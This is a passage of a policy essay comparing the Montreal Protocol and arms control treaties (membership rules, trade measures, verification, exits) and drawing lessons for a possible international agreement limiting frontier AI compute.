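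Nobody knows whether inspectors could reach that level for frontier AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, but their chips can either train a new model or run an existing one. Even the low estimate of chips smuggled into China would be enough for a frontier training run. An agreement that limits the construction of very large sites fits the models' assumptions better than one that limits what developers do inside them.

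## The ozone treaty: a small start that became universal

The Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known exception to the prediction that only two or three states will cooperate. It began in 1989 with about 30 parties. The *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* from IGSD, an American environmental institute, now lists 198, made up of all 193 UN members, the EU and four others.

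Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift upward and break down this ozone. The OECD calls the ozone layer a classic public good.

### Rules built around the largest users

The first ozone agreement, the 1985 Vienna Convention, obliged states to cooperate on future measures but required no direct action, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains. Governments added the first limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

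Each party first had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to half that level by the late 1990s, under the treaty text in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018). The official British text from the UK foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 therefore consumed 80. Governments could calculate this from factory and customs records without tracing every refrigerator.

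Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty could enter into force only once at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Eleven small states therefore could not have brought it into force. The European Community's 12 members alone could have met the requirement for the number of ratifications but not the one for consumption, and the Community's own ratification did not count in addition to theirs. When the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, its parties accounted for more than 80% of world consumption.

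The drafters also made consumption count in any later vote to cancel the 50% cut. Cancelling it required a two-thirds majority that represented two-thirds of the parties' consumption, so small users could not have done it on their own, however many there were.

Membership of the protocol became universal in September 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified it. The obligations grew as membership did. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. States ratify each amendment separately, so a membership count can be ambiguous. Of the protocol's 170 parties in September 1999, 136 had ratified the London amendment, 99 the 1992 Copenhagen amendment and 24 the 1997 Montreal amendment. Other states ratified the amendments later.

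### How the treaty changed an outsider's choice

The treaty raised the economic cost of staying out by restricting trade with non-parties in several steps. Under the amended version of UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting on 1 January 1990. The original version of UNEP's *Article 4* also required the parties to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those from non-parties. The parties also had to consider banning products made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but they later decided this was not feasible.

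Non-parties also found it harder to buy from members. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from its calculated consumption, so selling ten tonnes to a non-party used up ten tonnes of the seller's allowance. The London amendment banned these exports altogether. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, which made it harder for non-parties to make their own.

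The parties could exempt a non-party from the import bans if they found that it complied fully with the limits and it had supplied data to prove it. The trade measures therefore penalised exceeding the limits more than staying outside the treaty. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, could not join but followed the phase-out schedule.

Other rules made joining easier. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay the limits for ten years. Producers in other member states could slightly exceed their production limits to supply them in the meantime. In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich members pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined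 in 1991 and India in 1992.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these rules work together. A state trades equally with ten partners. Restraint costs it 5, net of the gains from its own cuts. It benefits from other states' cuts whether or not it joins, so the table omits that benefit. Because members restrict trade with outsiders, the state loses 1 for each partner inside the treaty if it stays out, and 1 for each partner still outside if it joins. The grace period reduces the cost of restraint to 3, and payments from the fund reduce it to 1.

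| Partners that have joined | Stay out | Join at full cost | Join with grace period | Join with grace period and fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −15 | −13 | −11 |
| 5 | −5 | −10 | −8 | −6 |
| 6 | −6 | −9 | −7 | **−5** |
| 7 | −7 | −8 | **−6** | −4 |
| 8 | −8 | **−7** | −5 | −3 |
| 10 | −10 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

The bold figures mark the point at which joining becomes better than staying out. At full cost, the state waits until eight partners have joined. With the grace period it waits for seven, and with the fund as well it waits for six. Without the trade ban, joining would leave the state worse off by the cost of restraint however many others had joined, so it would stay out unless the fund covered the entire cost.

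If all states were like this one, the two stable outcomes would be that no state joins the treaty or that every state does. The entry-into-force rule helped states avoid the outcome where none joins. The trade ban could not begin until states with two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so no early member had to cut off trade with most of the market.

South Korea's decision to join fits this account. Duncan Brack reported in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) that the country first expanded CFC production for export, but joined in 1992 when it faced losing access to members' markets.

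*Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the protocol, argues that one of the concessions, the ten-year grace period, made the agreement less stable because a country that built CFC factories during those years would have had more to lose when the limits began to apply. It also argues that developing countries could have demanded larger payments than they did.

### The dispute over what caused the cuts

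Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements predicts small coalitions, but he attributes the ozone treaty's large membership to its trade restrictions. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argued that the threat to restrict trade with non-parties was credible because the restrictions also helped the members that imposed them. Without restrictions, CFC production could have moved to non-parties, undoing some of the members' cuts and taking business from their companies.

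Murdoch and Sandler doubt that the treaty changed much at first. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, compared countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s with the cuts each would be expected to make if it followed only its own interests. National income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation. They concluded that the treaty might be "more symbolic" than real cooperation. The same test gave a different result for a European treaty on sulphur, so it does not always lead to a finding of self-interest. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, again found the CFC cuts consistent with states acting separately.

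American cost estimates make this plausible. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that meeting the protocol's original targets would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. If no other country acted, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion, roughly 65 times the cost. The United States therefore had reason to act alone, which the states in the previous section's simple model never do.

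The statistical evidence is weaker. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that Murdoch and Sandler had relied on a dataset in which many of the emission figures were estimates that overstated the cuts relative to what countries had reported to the UN. Wagner also suspected that the way the compilers filled the gaps had helped create the close relationship between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the dataset was the right one because it was the information policymakers had at the time. That is a reasonable defence of using it to study governments' choices, but it does little to support using it to measure how far emissions fell.

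Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected if each state acted alone with those expected if states managed CFCs together, and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect.

Barrett's position and Murdoch and Sandler's are easier to reconcile than they appear. The cuts that Murdoch and Sandler studied came in the late 1980s, mostly before the import ban took effect in 1990, so they cannot show whether the ban later brought in reluctant states. Rich countries may well have started for their own reasons, with trade measures and money then drawing in most of the others.

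Some evidence on ratification supports the second half of that account. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the field by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), describes Eric Neumayer's study of six treaties and 175 countries. How much a country traded helped explain whether it joined the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not whether it joined the other three. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental agreements, also links restrictions on economic activity to agreements growing more after they begin. Neither result proves that the restrictions caused states to join, since negotiators may put them in treaties that already have strong support.

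In *Why cooperate*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested whether countries had stayed out of the protocol to free ride on those that joined, and rejected that explanation. Some countries may have been slow to join because their parliaments were busy or they had few officials.

### Substitutes and the companies that made them

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed limits, but in 1986 it accepted the case for international limits. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

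DuPont and other CFC producers could sell substitutes to the same customers. Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, suggest that once the market for substitutes was large enough, these companies stood to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. They would then have preferred a treaty that every country joined, because each new member meant more customers for substitutes and fewer for cheap CFCs.

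Expectations matter in such a market. In Narita and Wagner's model, a new technology becomes cheaper to use as more countries adopt it. The first countries will adopt it only if they expect others to follow, so the same costs can lead to universal adoption or to none. Narita and Wagner argue that a long-term target can help by giving everyone the same expectation. The ozone treaty's published schedule of cuts may have done this for companies deciding whether to build factories for substitutes.

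Industry representatives also took part in the negotiations. An account by ADST, an American archive of diplomatic oral history, lists their involvement among the reasons for the protocol's success and contrasts it with the climate talks, where only governments negotiated. The account draws on the recollections of Robert Reinstein, who negotiated for the US on both ozone and climate. Industry's involvement probably helped more with CFCs than it would have with coal, because the largest CFC producers expected to sell the replacement.

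### How much one ratification encouraged another

If a treaty has a tipping point, each ratification should make the next more likely. Free riding would have the opposite effect.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to test whether other countries' decisions lead a government to ratify earlier or later. The test uses a model in which governments decide in every period whether to join, and the benefits of membership rise over time.

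Bellelli and colleagues report Wagner's estimate that countries' influence on one another shortened the time to ratify the ozone treaty by an average of 12%, or 208 days. That implies an average wait of about four years and nine months without this influence. Economic dependence and trade had the strongest effect, ahead of reputation and a sense of fairness. The overall effect was modest, and most countries would apparently have joined within a few years anyway.

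*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. Its simulations indicate that treaties can reach universal membership faster when their rules make membership more valuable as more states join.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 every country had joined the protocol, and its schedule had ended CFC production everywhere, apart from small exemptions. Reported production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006. The gas still leaked from old foam and refrigerators, but its concentration in the air was falling steadily, as expected.

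The fall in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25%. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, most likely in eastern Asia. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in China had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11.

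A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China in a study published in May 2019. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers combined these records with weather models and estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The source of the rest remained uncertain, partly because much of the world had no stations close enough to detect it.

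China's government increased inspections and action against illegal producers. In February 2021, two more papers in *Nature* reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average.

Scientists discovered the rise in emissions by measuring the air, about six years after it began. Neither China's membership nor the data that governments reported to the UN had revealed it. Membership mattered after the discovery because China was already bound by the ban and had accepted money from the fund to comply with it. Other governments could ask China to enforce a rule it had agreed to, instead of trying to persuade it to accept one.

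### What frontier AI shares with CFCs

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes: a handful of companies made most of them | Yes: American and Chinese companies build the leading models |
| Tradable inputs or products | Yes: chemicals, refrigerators and equipment | Partly: chips cross borders, but users can download or rent models |
| Ready substitute | Yes, and the same companies could sell it | No |
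| Measured harm | Yes: scientists could track ozone loss | Not for the largest risks |
| Low cost of restraint | Yes, by official American estimates | No, in the view of leading governments |
| Cheating visible from outside | Yes, after some years | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not |

The similarities make it possible to regulate frontier AI through a few companies and their suppliers, but they do not give those companies or their governments a reason to want regulation. DuPont could give up CFCs and keep many of its customers by selling them substitutes, but a developer that stops at a limit on training has no substitute for the income or strategic advantage it expects from a more capable model. Leading developers might have a motive more like DuPont's if the rule were one they could meet more cheaply than their rivals, such as strong security for model weights, because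 they could then want every competitor to face it.

The lack of measured harm from AI only partly separates it from the ozone case. Governments signed the protocol after scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but before they had established that CFCs caused it. Governments first accepted a 50% cut, then a complete phase-out once the evidence was stronger. An AI agreement could also begin before a catastrophic risk is proven, but its members would need some measurement that could settle whether to tighten the limits.

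Trade pressure also depends on the largest economies being on the same side. The European Union supported the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms, while the United States opposed it. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study which found that the more a country depended on one of the two, the more closely it followed that power's position. If the United States and China promoted rival AI agreements, the same dependence that spread the ozone treaty could divide other states between them.

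Even Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases and sectors instead. Restrictions on AI chips would be costly for the sellers too.

If an AI treaty based its limits on past compute, as the ozone treaty based its limits on 1986 levels, governments that expected it would also have a reason to build data centres first. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence that countries had changed their CFC production before the negotiations to obtain a better starting point, and that world production rose as a result. Compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so at that rate, choosing a base year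 one year later would increase the total allowance by the same factor.

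## Arms control: who had to join, and what happened when they did not

The ozone treaty could put trade pressure on outsiders because the largest economies backed it. Arms control treaties have rarely had that advantage. They limit things that governments value, and the states with the most weapons are often the least willing to join.

The table compares ten weapons treaties by who held the capability when governments negotiated the text, who had to ratify it before it took effect, which holders stayed out, and what happened afterward. It lists each treaty's status in December 2026.

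| Treaty | Main holders at the time | Who had to ratify | Holders that stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, UK, Japan, France, Italy | All five | None with a comparable fleet | Limited battleships until Japan left; ended in 1936 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Both | China | Removed 2,692 missiles; ended in 2019 |
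| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Both | China and smaller nuclear powers | Expired in February 2026 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, UK, France | United States, Soviet Union, UK | France, and China from 1964 | In force; outsiders tested in the atmosphere until 1980 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | United States, Soviet Union, UK, France, China | United States, Soviet Union, UK and 40 others | France and China until 1992; India, Israel, Pakistan | In force; nine states now have nuclear weapons |
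| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Soviet Union; the United States was destroying its stocks | United States, Soviet Union, UK and 19 others | No major holder | In force; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | United States, Russia | Any 65 | Syria until 2013; North Korea | In force; members destroyed all declared stocks |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (CTBT), 1996 | Five recognised nuclear powers; India, Israel, Pakistan | 44 named states | Nine of the 44 have not ratified | Not in force; very few tests |
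| Landmine convention, 1997 | Dozens of armies | Any 40 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | In force; five members left in 2025–26 |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Nine nuclear powers | Any 50 | All nine | In force; no nuclear power has joined |

### Agreements among the holders

The Washington Naval Treaty covered nearly all the world's modern battleships from the start. It allowed the United States and the United Kingdom 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The limits held for more than a decade. Navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Japan's navy resented its smaller share. Despite the treaty's nearly full coverage at the start, the limits ended in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice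 that it would withdraw.

The INF Treaty ended partly because of a state outside it. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy them. China was not a party and built many such missiles. In 2017, the commander of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China were a party.

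The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 on the legal ground that Russia had deployed a banned missile. American officials also argued that the treaty restrained the United States while China, which was not a party, could build such missiles freely. It is hard to say how much that argument mattered. The United States had accused Russia of the violation since 2014 without leaving, which suggests that the violation alone was not decisive, but the decision to leave may also reflect the change of president in 2017.

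New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The total included every warhead on a deployed long-range missile, but each deployed heavy bomber counted as only one, however many weapons it could carry. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of such treaties with dramatic cuts in the two stockpiles since the Cold War. The end of the Cold War also gave both governments reasons to cut, so the treaties were not the only cause, but they did let each side check that the other was cutting too.

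New START inspections paused during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply.

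US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China has refused to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have, The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reported. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* cites an estimate that China has at least 600 warheads and is adding about 100 a year. That stockpile is roughly 5% of the world total, up from about 1% when the United States and Russia signed New START.

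China would have added only about 100 warheads during the extra year Russia offered, so its growing arsenal is a poor argument against that offer. The lack of verification was a better reason to hesitate. China's growing arsenal is a reasonable argument against accepting the old limits for another decade.

Strategic arsenals had gone without binding limits before New START expired, although the president of the UN General Assembly said that the expiry left them without such limits for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The 1972 limits on offensive missiles lapsed in 1977, and the next treaty to limit strategic weapons took effect only in 1994. For much of that time, the two governments voluntarily kept to agreed limits, which is roughly what Russia proposed in 2025.

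The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps toward limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that Russia and the United States make deep cuts first. But the condition may still stand, because Trump said that morning that when the Chinese are asked to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

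### Three holders and many others

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not require every nuclear power to join before it took effect. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and took effect in October 1963, about two months after the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed it. France and China refused to join and together carried out more than 60 further atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

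The treaty still removed most of the fallout problem. French and Chinese tests account for about 7% of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests, while the two largest members had tested on an enormous scale in 1961 and 1962. Fallout is close to a total-effort problem, in which every test adds some harm, so an agreement among the biggest polluters achieved a great deal without France and China.

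The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. They had left underground tests out because they could not agree on how many inspections a ban would need. The treaty banned only tests that its members could already monitor, such as atmospheric tests, which foreign governments could detect from the radioactive debris.

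France and China eventually stopped atmospheric testing without joining the treaty. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France announced the following year that it would test underground. This suggests that a treaty can influence states outside it, although France could give in more easily once it was able to keep testing underground.

France and China also stayed out of the NPT until 1992. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states had ratified it, according to the European Nuclear Society. It allows only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons, and those five promise to pursue disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since the treaty would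 have let France and China keep their weapons, their absence mattered mainly because they could sell nuclear technology.

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) says on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* that 191 states have joined the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

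President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't explain all of that gap, because many members never wanted a bomb and others, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection. Of the four nuclear-armed states that the treaty doesn't recognise as nuclear powers, three never joined and the fourth left. States that most wanted the weapons tended to stay out, so comparing members with outsiders exaggerates the treaty's effect.

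Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not stop every state from seeking nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme. Before the war, they had mainly checked the sites that Iraq declared. Governments responded by negotiating stronger inspection rights, which each state has to accept separately.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed more seriously, even though it could not take effect until the Soviet Union ratified it. The convention banned an entire class of weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect. While a member, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme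 only in 1992. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for inspectors from the start. They visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites because the same equipment may make either pesticides or nerve gas. Members also restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, which gave American chemical companies a reason to support ratification. The United States ratified days before the convention took effect in April 1997. By 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria made an incomplete declaration when it joined in 2013, and its forces later used chemical weapons, but investigators were able to establish this and name those responsible.

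Inspectors at chemical plants and data centres face much the same problem, since legitimate and forbidden work can use the same equipment. The chemical precedent is encouraging because companies accepted the visits. It is weaker as a guide to verification, because checking what a chip has been computing is harder than testing a sample for a banned chemical.

### Forty-four states with a veto

The CTBT was meant to complete the ban on nuclear testing that the 1963 treaty began. Its text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion. To make sure the ban would bind every state that might build a bomb, negotiators listed 44 states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks. All 44 must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

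CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) reports that 179 states had ratified the treaty as of July 2026, but it was still not in force. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* lists the nine states that still had to ratify it before it could take effect as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. During the negotiations, India objected to this entry-into-force rule as unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. The rule was adopted anyway, and India has been able to block the treaty's entry into force ever since.

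States that have not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can wait for each other to do so. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The ratification dates in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that, of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty enters into force, Indonesia was the most recent to do so, in 2012. The same dates can be used to test other rules for entry into force.

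| Entry-into-force rule | When the CTBT would have taken effect |
|---|---|
| Any five ratifications | 1998, with Fiji, Qatar, Uzbekistan, Japan and Micronesia |
| Any 60 ratifications | 2001 |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | Not yet |
| The 44 named states (the actual rule) | Not yet |

The table assumes that states would have ratified at the same pace under every rule, although some might have hesitated if ratification had bound them at once. The length of the list explains only part of the deadlock. A list of just the five recognised nuclear powers would also have failed, because neither the United States nor China has ratified. A rule requiring only a set number of ratifications would have brought the treaty into force quickly, but at first the treaty would have bound mostly states with no plans to test.

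The test ban has had some effect even though it is not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) cites more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, a drop from an average of about 40 a year to less than one every two years. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and only North Korea has openly tested since.

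The treaty did not cause all of that decline. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty existed. Experienced nuclear powers can also study their weapons with computer simulations. Restraint may not last, since both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

Governments built most of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without waiting for it to enter into force. The CTBTO has certified 307 of 337 planned facilities, which monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. China and the United States host some of them, although neither has ratified the treaty. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and the treaty's inspectors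 cannot visit the sites to check.

### Breadth without the main holders

A treaty that omits the main holders of a weapon may still change their conduct if it creates a norm, a shared expectation that even outsiders hesitate to break. The usual example is the convention banning anti-personnel landmines. China, Russia and the United States all stayed out of it (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026).

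Several states outside the Mine Ban Treaty still changed their behaviour. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still did in the early 2020s, and governments nearly stopped trading them openly. In 2014 the United States limited its own use of them to the Korean peninsula. States with good reason to fear Russia joined the treaty even though Russia had not. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined over the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012.

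The case for a norm is weaker than this list suggests. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the convention, so public pressure may have produced both the convention and the American policy change. A later administration dropped the 2014 limits, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the convention. Russia has used mines heavily in its invasion of Ukraine.

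That invasion then led five members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of rising threats from Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these the most exits ever from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland.

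Estonia (2025) told the other members that a "drastically deteriorated security environment" had led it to reassess its needs. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argued that leaving the treaty endangers civilians long after a war ends, because mines stay in the ground. Stohl's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* described the withdrawal announcements as an erosion of a 30-year norm. Both objections can be right even if the five governments judged the military threat correctly.

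The convention had 165 members in March 2025, so five departures reduced its membership by only about 3%. But the loss was more serious than that percentage suggests, because the five were among the members most likely to need mines against a non-member that uses them. Most other members give up little by staying. The norm influenced Russia's neighbours for 13 to 22 years, then failed when they thought war was a serious possibility.

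The exit rule may also have encouraged them to leave early. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that thinks it might need mines in a future war therefore has to leave in peacetime.

The nuclear ban treaty is a harder test because none of the nine nuclear powers has joined. It took effect in January 2021 and had 75 parties and 26 further signatories by November 2026, according to allAfrica. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* finds that about three and a half years after it opened for signature, the treaty began to gain members more slowly than the other main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

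At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, members of the nuclear ban treaty rejected nuclear deterrence and called on all other states to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. Members can provide this help without a nuclear power's consent.

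No arsenal has shrunk because of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's editorial describes the major nuclear powers as racing to improve and in some cases expand their forces. Supporters expect stigma to work over decades, and the treaty has been in force for less than six years. The landmine record is weak evidence that a norm against nuclear weapons would work, because landmines were a minor weapon for most of the armies that gave them up, while nuclear powers regard their arsenals as central to their survival. Recent exits from the landmine treaty weaken that evidence further.

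### Controlling supply

States can also restrict what outsiders can buy. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven governments responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment and material.

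The group's founders were chosen for what they could sell. France was included even though it was still outside the NPT, because buyers could otherwise have turned to it. The Soviet Union joined despite the Cold War because it also had little to gain from more nuclear powers. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

The controls raised costs and caused delays, but they did not fully stop nuclear technology from spreading. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with parts from a factory in Malaysia, which did not belong to the group. As more countries learned to make nuclear equipment, the group had to grow, and it now has 48 members.

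As the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew, exceptions became harder to refuse or police. The group decides by consensus, yet in 2008 the United States persuaded it to exempt India from its main condition for nuclear exports. China joined in 2004 and later supplied reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement allowed this. A supply agreement can start with a handful of states, but it only delays the spread of a technology and needs new members as more states learn to produce it.

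### Coverage and the growth of outsiders

The method for calculating capability coverage also works for nuclear treaties, with warheads in place of compute. The shares below use January 2025 estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which put the world total at about 12,240 warheads.

| Treaty | Share of world warheads held by members | What the treaty requires of those members |
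|---|---|---|
| New START, until it expired | 87% | A limit on deployed strategic warheads |
| NPT | 96% | To pursue disarmament, with no fixed limit |
| CTBT, by signature | 97% | No tests, once in force |
| CTBT, by ratification | 4% | No tests, once in force |
| Nuclear ban treaty | 0% | Complete disarmament |

NPT members hold 96% of the world's warheads, but that figure is misleading because the treaty's firm limits apply to members that have none. The measure should instead weight states by how easily they could build a bomb, which would give Germany and Japan large weights and exclude the five recognised nuclear powers. Weighting states by their current share of compute would be misleading in the same way for an AI agreement that limits future developers but exempts existing ones.

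Coverage in a single year also doesn't show how quickly an outsider can grow while members stand still. At 100 new warheads a year, China's entire stockpile would take nine or ten years to reach the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. AI compute can grow much faster. If the United States froze its stock and a country with China's current share expanded 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of world sales, that country would catch up in a little over two years. Export controls would probably slow it down. Even so, the lead that a treaty among the leaders depends on could disappear within one or two review periods, whereas New START lasted 15 years.

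### The treaties that never came about

All ten treaties in the first table were signed, which makes them a biased sample. Governments tend to sign when the terms suit them, and talks that would have required a real sacrifice often fail or never begin. Bernauer and colleagues gave the same warning about environmental treaties.

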